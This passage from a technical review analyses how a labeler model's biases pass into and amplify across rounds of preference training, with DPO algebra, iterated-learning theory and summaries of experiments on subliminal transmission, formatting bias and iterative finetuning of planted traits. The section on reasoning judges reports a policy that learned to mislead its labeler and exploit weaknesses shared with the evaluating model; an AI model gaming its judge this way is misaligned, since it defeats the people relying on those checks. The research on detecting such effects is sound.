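The same holds if training continues from the latest weights but the penalty is still measured against the original model, at least when each round reaches its optimum. In practice, rounds usually stop before the optimum, so the policy may take several rounds to reach 55%.

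Five rounds with resets and a $\beta$ of 0.5 produce the same policy as a single round with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Resetting the reference every round therefore weakens the penalty's protection, even though $\beta$ has not changed.

In this example, the policy's bias grows by a constant amount each round on the log-odds scale, even though the labeler is no more biased in round 20 than in round 1.

Differences in quality add up in the same way, so a bias prevails only where it is larger than the difference in quality. Suppose the first reply is better by 0.05 and the frame favours the second by 0.1. The worse reply then has a net advantage of 0.05, which raises its probability to 52% after one round and 62% after five. If the first reply is better by 0.3, it keeps a net advantage of 0.2 and becomes more likely with each round. Repeated training thus makes a framing bias most damaging when the two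 replies are nearly equal in quality, which is also where Huang found labelers most sensitive to wording.

Hard labels weaken the limit that $\beta$ sets. If a labeler always picks the same response from a pair, the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the policy's preference for that response grows, and no finite preference minimises it. How far the policy moves then depends on the number of training steps and the rest of the data.

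The algebra also treats the two responses as fixed, but a policy seldom writes exactly the same reply twice. A bias can accumulate only if $d_f$ favours some recurring feature, such as advice to hold back. If every question asks whether the labeler approves of acting, a bias towards the word "no" consistently favours such advice. If half of the questions ask whether the labeler opposes acting, the effects largely cancel.

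### When each policy becomes the next labeler

The calculation changes when a trained policy labels data for its successor, because the labeler's own bias can then change. A simple model of this is

$$b_{t+1} = \lambda b_t + c$$

where $b_t$ is the bias of the labeler in generation $t$, in percentage points. The factor $\lambda$ is the share of that bias which the next labeler inherits, and $c$ is the bias that each generation acquires afresh, for example from chat training. Inheritance takes several steps. If a policy's writing picks up half of the bias in its labels, and 60% of that carries over when the policy starts judging, $\lambda$ is 0.3.

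When $\lambda$ is below 1, the bias settles at $c/(1-\lambda)$, whatever the first labeler's bias was. As an illustration, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 4 points. If the first labeler is unbiased, the bias rises to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points over the next four rounds and approaches 8. If the first labeler has a bias of 20 points, the bias falls to 14, 11 and 9.5 over the next three rounds and also approaches 8.

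When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the bias grows by $c$ every generation. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the bias compounds. With $\lambda$ at 1.1 and $c$ still at 4, a bias that starts at zero reaches 4, 8.4 and 13.2 points in the first three generations and about 64 by the tenth. The straight-line rule must eventually fail, because a gap in percentage points cannot exceed 100.

These cases are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the bias reaches 4, 7.6 and 10.8 points in the first three generations, not far below the figures for 1.1, but it eventually levels off at 40. Growth over three rounds is therefore weak evidence that a bias will keep growing.

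Unbiased labels can stabilise the chain. If they make up a share $h$ of the training labels, and the inherited bias shrinks in proportion, $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda(1-h)$. A $\lambda$ of 1.1 then falls below 1 once $h$ exceeds about 9%. The bias can still settle at a high level. It settles at 33 points with 20% unbiased labels and at about 9 points with 50%. These figures assume that $c$ comes from something other than the labels, so better labels do not reduce it.

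Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound with the same structure. In their set-up, people label $m$ new examples each round, the current model labels $k$ more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. If training never produces a model whose bias differs by more than $\delta$ from that of its training data, the total amplification stays within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

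however many rounds follow. With one human label for every nine model labels and a $\delta$ of 2 points, the bound is 20 points. The succession formula gives the same number when $\lambda$ is 1, $c$ is 2 and $h$ is 10%. Without human labels there is no bound. Taori and Hashimoto measure bias relative to the human labels, so any bias in those labels does not count.

Whether $\delta$ is small depends on how the model turns its probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, where the dataset tags two thirds of them as nurses. A model that always picks the more probable tag labels every new photo "nurse", which makes the next dataset more skewed. A model that samples its tags labels about two thirds of the new photos "nurse", so the proportion stays the same. In their text generation experiments, toxicity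 and repetition grew over the rounds, but sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

Preference labelers face the same choice. If a labeler leans 60–40 towards inaction on a set of near-tied dilemmas, soft labels pass on 60–40, while hard labels that record only the likelier winner can pass on 100–0. Hard labels are therefore one way $\lambda$ can exceed 1. But the proof does not carry over directly, because Taori and Hashimoto assume a fixed distribution of inputs to be labeled. In preference training, the labeler judges the policy's own responses, which change as the policy does.

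### Chains of learners drift towards their own leanings

Cognitive scientists studied a similar loop, called iterated learning, long before language models labeled data. Each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses that rule to produce examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which every learner uses Bayesian inference. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible rule a probability before the learner sees any examples. The learner multiplies each rule's prior probability by how well the rule explains the examples, rescales the results to sum to one, and picks a rule at random with those probabilities.

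Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding any given rule in such a chain converges to its prior probability. If the rules in one generation already follow the prior, their examples have exactly the distribution that the next learner expects, so updating on them gives back the prior on average. Standard results on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, show that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, provided learners can move between rules. This requires the rules to agree on some cases or the examples to contain some noise.

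Their worked example uses two languages, but it applies equally to two rules for giving advice, "recommend acting" and "recommend leaving things alone". The prior probability of the second rule is 60%. The two rules agree on half of all cases, each learner sees one example, and 5% of examples depart from the rule that produced them. If the first learner follows "recommend acting", the probability that a learner follows "recommend leaving things alone" is 36% in the next generation, then 50%, then 56%, approaching 60%. If the first learner follows "recommend leaving things alone", the probabilities are 76%, 66% and 63%, also approaching 60%. Both sequences follow the succession formula, with $\lambda$ at about 0.4 and $c$ at about 36 points.

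Bias cannot grow without limit in such a chain, because nothing moves it past the prior. The influence of the first learner's view fades, while the prior affects every generation. A labeler's bias that is weaker than the learners' own leaning in the same direction grows until it matches that leaning, and a stronger one decays. A question worded the same way in every generation's labeling prompt is more like the prior than like the first learner's view, because it also affects every generation.

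Giving every generation more data slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. However, Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that increasing the amount of training data slightly but steadily from one generation to the next can keep a chain from losing what it was taught.

The outcome is more extreme if learners always choose the most probable rule instead of sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish found that these chains centre on the peak of the prior, with a spread that depends on the noise and on how much the rules overlap. In the two-rule example, "leave alone" ends up at about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, even one of 51%. The final bias is still bounded, but it can be far larger than the leaning that caused it.

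### Applying the result to language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to models that learn from each other's outputs. They prove that when learners choose the most probable rule, all the probability eventually gathers on a single rule at a peak of the prior, which may be a local one. If a filter, such as a labeler, rejects some rules in each generation, the chain ends at a peak among the rules the filter allows. In a training pipeline, the outcome would then depend on both the policy's biases and the labeler's.

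In one of their experiments, a sentence in a prompt acted as a prior. Models saw examples of which objects switch on a light, guessed the rule, and generated examples for the next generation. One object was named "screen", and the researchers tried six prompts, some with a stray instruction such as to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the true rule, the probability that a model's rule had the screen "off" climbed over generations to nearly 1 under five of the six prompts. The bias came from wording, but the models learned only from examples in their prompts, without any training.

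In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) also left the weights unchanged. They ran chains of 12 steps. At each step, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and a simulated coin with that probability of heads produced the flips for the next step. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and the estimates drifted towards 0% and 100%, as people's do in similar experiments. A model's prior can favor extreme values, so convergence to it can still produce extreme judgments.

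Fine-tuning departs from the theory in several ways. The proofs assume that all learners start with the same prior. Restarting every generation from one base model comes close to this, but continuing to train the latest model does not, because it starts with what it learned in earlier rounds. Later experiments compare the two approaches. Ren and colleagues argue that the learners only need to lean in the same direction, and they saw the same pattern when they mixed different models in one chain. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning does not strictly follow Bayes' rule, partly because developers usually stop training before a model has fully learned its data. Zhu and Griffiths describe neural networks as still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

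Iterated learning describes imitation better than it describes preference optimisation, and this is its most serious mismatch with AI feedback. A learner in the theory is modelled as reproducing the examples it sees, whereas a policy in preference training is trained to score well and can make the winning kind of response far more common than it was in the data. As the log-odds calculation showed, a policy can keep shifting indefinitely, past any prior, when the labeler is fixed and the reference resets every round.

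Ren and colleagues tested repeated preference training, using DPO on Llama 2 7B with another model as the labeler. Responses grew longer over the rounds, and instructing the labeler to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. Both results fit their theory, but they also fit a labeler that simply rewards length in every round, so the test cannot distinguish the policy's bias from the labeler's.

Even with imitation alone, a trend can reverse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on generated text for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. A measure of how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They had predicted this reversal from a version of iterated learning in which language also needs pressure to communicate.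 They call the link between the theory and language models a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. Bias can also grow separately from "model collapse", the loss of variety that often follows when models train on their own text. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that political bias in GPT-2 kept growing even when collapse was mitigated.

### Models that reward themselves

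In self-rewarding training, the policy supplies its own rewards, so the labeler changes whenever the policy does. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved guarantees for a simple version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. The reference resets to the current policy every round. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

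$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the log-odds between two responses by $1+1/\beta$, whereas a fixed labeler only adds to them. With the illustrative $\beta$ of 0.5, the factor is 3. A policy that prefers one reply 55% of the time reaches 65% after one round, 86% after two and more than 99% after three. An exact tie would stay a tie, but any preference, including one left by an earlier labeler's framing bias, grows towards certainty.

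What Fu and colleagues guarantee is confidence. They count a prompt as a failure if the final policy gives its own most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they show that after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of responses each, the share of failures is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

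The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. A model that gives its top response to every prompt 50% of the time has a $\kappa_0$ of 2, and one that does so 1% of the time has a $\kappa_0$ of 100. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start, and present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

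The theorem does not support that last claim for a bias in what the model prefers. "Poor" here means unsure, and the final model becomes confident in whichever response it ranks highest itself. A model that starts with a slight preference for inaction could become certain of that preference and still satisfy the guarantee. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not meant to fit any true outside preference.

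The assumptions about the starting model are also strong. In every round and on every prompt, the most likely response must have a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ and exceed the second most likely by a margin $\gamma$. The set of models that training can reach must contain the optimal one. These conditions are plausible for one-word verdicts but hard to meet for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003.

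The minimum $p_{\min}$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/p_{\min}$. The term that shrinks is then never larger than the term that stays, and extra rounds can lower the bound by at most half. Recovery from a very unsure starting model is therefore weaker than the exponential term suggests.

A reward based on the policy's own probabilities doesn't require asking the labeler a question, so wording can't bias it directly. But many self-rewarding systems do prompt the model to judge its responses, so the frame can affect the reward. Suppose such a labeler favours one reply by 0.1 because of the frame, plus a tenth of the policy's current log-odds for that reply. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and a reference that resets to the current policy each round, each round multiplies the existing log-odds by 1.2 and adds 0.2. The favoured reply's probability rises from 50% to 55% after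 one round and to 82% after five, compared with 73% after five for the fixed labeler. If the penalty is always measured against the original model, the multiplier is only 0.2, and the probability settles at about 56%.

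## Experiments on whether a labeler's bias reaches the model it trains

All of these calculations assume that training passes a labeler's bias on to the policy. A few experiments test this, mostly by deliberately adding a bias and comparing the resulting policy with one trained without it.

### A reworded rubric

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, changed only the wording of the labeler's rubric and trained policies by DPO on the resulting labels. The labeler still passed its benchmark, but in the domain where its labels had shifted, these policies won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness against policies trained under the original rubric.

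The labels shifted only modestly. On test samples from the same domains, the labeler's agreement with human preferences fell by 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 7.1 for harmlessness. At least those shares of the labels must have flipped, and probably more, since flips towards the human choice would have offset some of the flips away from it.

The two rubrics were not strictly frames, because the new ones gave more weight to qualities such as brevity, and a labeler that followed them faithfully would judge some pairs differently. The win rates measure overall quality, as judged by another model, not whether a policy leans to one side of a contested question.

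### A preference hidden in labels on number lists

When a rubric favours brevity, the winning responses are shorter, and a policy can learn the preference from that difference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels can also pass on a preference unrelated to the responses, an effect called subliminal learning. The policy and the labeler were separate copies of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy had no special instructions. It received short number sequences such as 796, 689, 494 and wrote five continuations of each. The labeler had a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads first) telling it that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.

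The researchers scored each list from the labeler's probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict. They took the list's log-probability under the animal prompt and subtracted its log-probability under a neutral prompt, so the score reflected only what the animal prompt had changed. For example, a list with a log-probability of −40.0 under the cat prompt and −40.5 under the neutral one would score +0.5. Of the five lists, the one with the highest score became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser.

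The team then trained one policy on these labels, one on the same labels reversed, and a control on labels made with the neutral prompt alone. Each policy answered 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. With DPO, the cat labels raised the preference for cats by 5.47 relative to the control, and the reversed labels lowered it by 7.87, a gap of 13.34. The paper gives no unit for these figures, so they are most useful when compared with each other.

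The table shows the total gap for three animals after the first and second rounds. In the second round, each trained policy wrote new lists, the labeler ranked them as before, and the researchers trained the policy again.

| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
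| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate the winning lists, had much smaller effects than DPO for cats and lions. DPO also learns from the losing lists. But DPO used up to 30,000 examples and fine-tuning used 10,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

The bias transferred least for pandas. After DPO, the policy trained on panda labels favoured pandas more than its reversed counterpart did on 52% of questions, about the rate expected by chance. The figures were 82% for cats and 96% for lions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the labeler's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with, but they did not test this. They chose all three animals because the labeler already showed some preference for them, so an arbitrary preference might transfer less well.

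The paper's abstract states that the transmitted traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but the second-round results support this only for fine-tuning, where the gap grew by 42% to 65%. For cats, all of that growth came from the reversed labels, and the policy trained on the cat labels hardly changed (from 0.90 above the control to 0.89). With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals.

Neither pattern matches the steady growth predicted for a fixed labeler and a reference policy that is reset every round. That prediction assumes that the labels keep favouring the same features equally strongly, which may stop being true once the policy writes different lists. Chance may also contribute to the mismatch, since the reported margins of error cover variation among the 50 questions but not among training runs.

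A further test was closer to ordinary AI feedback. The policy wrote two lists, and the labeler chose the one that better matched its "inner preferences". The researchers averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders of the lists, much as Lee and colleagues had done. When the bias came only from the system prompt, training did not transmit it in the expected direction. The policy trained on the labels favoured the target animal more than its reversed counterpart did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A labeler already trained to favour the animal transmitted the preference better for lions and pandas, but not for cats. The choice between two lists seems to carry a hidden preference much less reliably than the labeler's internal probabilities do.

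### The same kind of bias under GRPO

Subtracting a neutral labeler's score isolates the bias, but ordinary pipelines do not do this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the labeler's full score as the reward in GRPO. They trained two small models as policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and each labeler was a copy of the policy's starting model. They gave the labeler a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The policy wrote lists of invented words or numbers, under rules that kept out the animals' names. The reward for each list was its log-probability under the labeler, standardised within groups of eight lists.

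The researchers paired each run with a second run that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but whose labeler had a different favourite animal, such as slugs instead of warblers. After 80 updates, they measured how far apart the two policies' preferences between the animals had moved. They needed the second run because any labeler of this kind also rewards lists that look typical, which moves the policy too. The animal-specific part of the reward made up only 0.4% to 4% of the labelers' total effect. The rest favours some lists over others, so it does not cancel within GRPO as a uniform shift would, but it affects both runs and largely cancels when they are compared.

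The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two policies, two ways of biasing the labeler, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two cells failed because the policy wrote too few valid lists. Kim and Choi found transmission in 17 of the other 46, always in the direction of the labeler's bias, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one of the 17 findings is likely to be false. They did not detect transmission in the other 29 cells, one of which narrowly missed the threshold, but this does not prove that there was none. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between cells, left 10 findings at a false-discovery rate of 10%.

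The effects were small. Across the 18 cells, the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between the twins by about 7% on average. If one twin gave both names the same probability, the other would give them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

Kim and Choi also tested the cause directly in two cells. They scored every list with both labelers and split the reward into the average of the two scores and an animal-specific part, on which the labelers differed. When they trained on the average alone, the policies moved about as far from their starting point as they had with the full reward, but the effect fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. This is good evidence that the animal-specific part, though small, transmitted the preference. Doubling that part did not reliably double the effect, which rose to 0.118 in the first cell and fell to 0.045 in the second.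 With only eight pairs of runs per condition, neither of these last two changes was statistically significant.

### Four conditions for transmission

To explain why some cells showed transmission and others did not, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. The first two come from an approximation of what a single update does:

$$S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i k_i$$

Here $S$ is half the difference between the twins' changes in preference, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For each list $i$, $d_i$ is half the difference between the two labelers' standardised scores. The term $k_i$ measures how much the policy's preference for the first animal rises when that list is made more likely.

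The first stage, emission, requires the labeler's preference to show up in its scores. Scores must differ more between labelers that prefer different animals than between labelers that prefer the same animal but have different prompts or fine-tuning runs. This held in 45 of the 46 cells. For example, a labeler that preferred elephants tended to favour invented words that shared letters with "elephant". With number lists, the preferred animal affected whether the labeler favoured larger or smaller numbers.

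The second is absorption, which means that the favoured lists must move the policy's preference. Suppose the labelers' difference $d$ is +0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If $k$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, the sum of $dk$ is 0.2 and the preference moves. If $k$ is 2 for both, the contributions cancel, so the bias in the scores has no effect on the policy's choice of animal. Across 35 cells, absorption measured before training correlated at 0.49 with the eventual effect. That makes it a useful but far from decisive predictor, and the cell with the strongest absorption showed no detectable transmission.

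In the third stage, which Kim and Choi call transfer, the small pushes must add up over the 80 updates. The policy's lists change as it trains, so the alignment between the labeler's scores and the policy's preference can appear, disappear or reverse. In one cell, the alignment was close to zero at the start and developed only during training.

The fourth stage is behaviour, where the shifted preference changes the answers a user would see. This happened least. In the 12 cells where the researchers sampled answers, the choice of animal shifted in only two, by less than a percentage point, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

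Kim and Choi applied the same stages to traits that a developer would care about more, running 12 further cells in which one labeler loved being rude, harsh or persuasive and its counterpart loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only meaningless lists. Seven cells showed transmission at some point in training, and six showed it at the end. But in two of those six, the policy had moved away from its labeler's trait relative to its twin. The choices implied by the policies' answer probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. A biased labeler can therefore push a policy in the opposite direction, so a study that looks only for imitation could miss the effect.

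### Rewording the labeler's prompt

Kim and Choi wrote eight versions of each system prompt, all expressing the same love of an animal, which makes part of their study a test of wording. In one experimental condition, the policy moved away from the labeler's animal under the original wording. When the researchers changed only the wording and repeated the runs, the effect did not hold under either of two other versions. So a small change to a labeler's prompt can alter what the policy learns, even if the meaning stays the same.

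Absorption did not reliably predict which wording would transmit more. For each of 12 pairs of animals, the researchers trained policies under the wordings with the highest and lowest absorption. The high-absorption wording transmitted more in only three pairs. A developer could therefore not rely on absorption to choose a safe wording, although it did help identify which pairs of animals were likely to show an effect.

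Changing the labeler's stated attitude toward an animal had less effect than the change in meaning would suggest. Kim and Choi replaced "You love" with "You hate" or with a neutral statement that the labeler had read about the animal. With number lists, the labelers' preferences for larger or smaller numbers stayed largely the same. They established transmission in five of six cells with "love", three with "hate" and two with the neutral statement. A labeler told to hate an animal could thus make its policy favour that animal, compared with a twin policy whose labeler was told to hate the other animal.

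When every prompt named both animals and only the attitudes were swapped, the difference in the labelers' scores fell to a fifth or less of its original size on the researchers' measure. The direction of the bias therefore came mostly from the presence of the animal's name, while the attitude affected its strength.

If the same thing happens with moral questions, comparing "approve" with "oppose" would miss part of the bias. Both questions about the deer contain the word "euthanize", so any preference that word creates in the labeler would show up in the average lean, not in the gap between frames. This parallel is only suggestive, because a labeler has far more information to use when it judges advice than when it scores a list of numbers.

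### Labelers from a different model family

Kim and Choi established transmission only when the labeler was built on the policy's own starting model. They also had a Qwen labeler score the Llama policy and a Llama labeler score the Qwen policy. These labelers still showed their preferences in their scores in 45 of 46 cells, but no cell met the criterion for transmission. None of the 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter labelers met it either, including those with labelers from the policy's own family.

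Absorption appears to explain this result, since different models associate an animal with different lists. On the same lists, an outside labeler's animal-specific scores had an average correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the policy's own model, so most of the lists an outside labeler favoured would not move this policy.

The null result is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests with the other family used eight pairs of runs per cell, while every cell with established transmission had at least 16. A fairer comparison, pooled over all cells, still found a clearly larger effect when the labeler and the policy were the same model. Transmission across families is weaker, but these experiments cannot show that it is zero.

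This is reassuring for developers who use a large outside model as the labeler, at least about hidden preferences in meaningless text. It is less informative about moral advice. If replies recommending inaction tend to win, a policy can learn that pattern from the replies and their labels, even if it does not share the labeler's weights.

### How few biased labels are enough

A model can easily learn a bias toward visible features such as formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs and removed every example with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in format and the formatted one always won. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model would choose the formatted version about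 half the time.

Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when pairs favouring lists made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. The preference for bold text rose more slowly at first, from 57.5% to 61% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, but reached 88% at 0.7%.

These labels were unusually easy to learn from because they all pointed in the same direction, the paired responses differed in nothing else, and the researchers had removed the examples that might have contradicted them. A framing bias would mostly affect close cases, where the responses differ in many ways and other labels may pull in the opposite direction. A similar effect would probably take more than 0.7% of labels, though no one has measured how many.

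A labeler's bias can also fail to reach the trained model. In the same tests, GPT-4 Turbo chose the formatted version 76% to 90% of the time for each of six features, including bold text, lists and emojis. Zephyr, a model trained by DPO on GPT-4's labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, chose the version with a list 50% of the time and the one with bold text only 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback labels were less biased because GPT-4 had scored four specific qualities, such as honesty and truthfulness, instead of giving one overall preference. The comparison is loose, however, because GPT-4 worked from different prompts in the tests and in the UltraFeedback labeling.

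Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train policies. When they applied ordinary DPO to a version of Llama 3 8B that already formatted heavily, bold text and lists became more common under every reward model, including the one trained without the added pairs. The reward model trained with the extra bold examples pushed the policy further towards bold text, so the planted bias passed from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy.

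Online training passed more of the labeler's bias to the model than offline training did. In the offline version of DPO, the policy wrote all of its responses before training began. In the online version, the researchers divided the same 60,000 prompts into three batches, and the policy wrote new responses for each batch after training on the previous one. Training on the first batch of 20,000 produced about as much bias as offline training on all 60,000, and the later batches increased it. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also scores new responses throughout training, produced more bias than offline DPO as well.

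The likely reason is that formatting is easier to change than quality. Offline training can only teach the policy to prefer the formatted responses it wrote at the start. In online training, a policy that has begun to use more lists writes new responses with still more of them, and the reward model scores those higher. However, the experiment does not isolate this explanation. Online DPO also reset the reference policy after each batch, and PPO started with a weaker penalty (0.01, compared with DPO's 0.1). Either difference alone could have increased the bias.

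### Labelers that reason before scoring

Reasoning makes many labelers less sensitive to wording, so it might also protect the policies they train. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared labelers with and without reasoning, though they studied errors in general and did not vary the wording. They treated the judgments of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, used these models as labelers in GRPO, and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting policies.

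With labelers that did not reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own labeler. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, because the policies had learned to exploit labeler errors that gpt-oss-120b did not share. Larger labelers delayed this but did not prevent it. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt also failed to prevent it, as did a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

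Policies trained by reasoning labelers did better by the same standard, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But the researchers read the outputs and found that a high-scoring policy had learned to mislead the labeler instead of answering well. The same outputs also scored highly with GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The policy had exploited weaknesses shared by several models, including the one meant to check the result.

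A labeler's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter labeler without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter labeler with reasoning scored 85.9, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with the smaller labeler far more highly. A fixed test set contains only responses written before training, so it can miss the new responses a policy learns to produce because its labeler overrates them. For the same reason, a small framing bias on a fixed set of dilemmas does not guarantee a small bias in the policy. An evaluator model with the same framing bias as the labeler may not detect the problem at all.

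### The missing moral test

These experiments measure overall quality, favourite animals, tone and formatting. None measures whether a moral framing effect passes from the labels to the policy. The experiments that change a labeler's prompt also change its criteria or have it score text with no moral content.

In a direct test, a labeler would judge one pair of replies to each of a set of dilemmas twice, once after the "approve" question and once after the "oppose" question. Researchers would then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of labels, and count how often each copy advised acting in new dilemmas. They would need to train each copy several times, since the effects in Kim and Choi's study were often smaller than the variation between runs. A third copy, trained on human labels for the same pairs, would help reveal any bias the labeler has under both questions.

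## Experiments on whether a bias grows over several rounds

A bias that reaches the policy in one round can fade in the next, so researchers have to repeat the cycle and measure the bias after each round to learn whether it grows. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, covering a wider range of traits and training methods than earlier work. They found that a model trained on its predecessor's outputs usually keeps a trait or loses it, rather than strengthening it. The title calls this "mostly idempotent" because an idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

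### Seven planted traits

The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and misalignment (here, reckless financial advice). Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few examples of one trait to produce a seed model. They trained a new model on text the seed model generated, then trained another on the new model's text, and so on. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the latest model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, with separate scores for trait strength and coherence. A trait counted as having grown if its score reached at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later.

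The 15-point threshold filters out noise in the scores, but it also hides smaller changes. A rise from 40 to 50 would not count, although a framing bias that grew by 10 points would matter. A seed model that scored above 85 could not have met the threshold.

The team tried three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, document training and direct preference optimization (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. In document training, each model learned from standalone texts that its predecessor had generated from a neutral opening line, a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web pages. With these first two methods, each round normally restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass to the next model only through the generated text.

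The bias grew in 12 of the 270 document-training runs, or 4.4%. Five of the 12 involved bliss, five NVIDIA and two misalignment. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, bliss and misalignment grew in some runs where each model learned from 30 documents, but held steady or decayed when each learned from 50.

Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. When each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing. This suggests that much of the growth in small runs was due to chance. A sample of 30 answers can easily overrepresent a trait, and the next model then learns the exaggerated version.

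Replications support that reading. Roe and colleagues took cases where a trait had grown during supervised fine-tuning and reran them with new random seeds. The growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs (25%) that reused the original seed model, ranging from none of 20 runs for lucky to 20 of 30 for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, growth recurred in only 1 of 170 runs. But this last figure makes the growth look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait properly and so had nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples was enough to raise a model's score from just above 5 to above 40.

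### Preference training that continues or restarts

Growth was much more common under DPO. After a first round that planted the trait, the winning response in each pair came from the latest model and the losing response from the original one. Training continued from the latest checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which also served as the reference policy. With 80 or more pairs per round, the lucky trait grew at every penalty strength tested. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The lucky trait still grew when the losing responses came from a more recent model instead of the original.

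When each round restarted from the original model, the lucky and misanthropy scores hardly rose. The one exception used a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another.

The contrast resembles the earlier log-odds calculation for a fixed labeler, in which shifts add up only if the reference policy moves. However, the winning responses here come from a model that changes every round. If DPO on such pairs reached its exact optimum, the next policy would be

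$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

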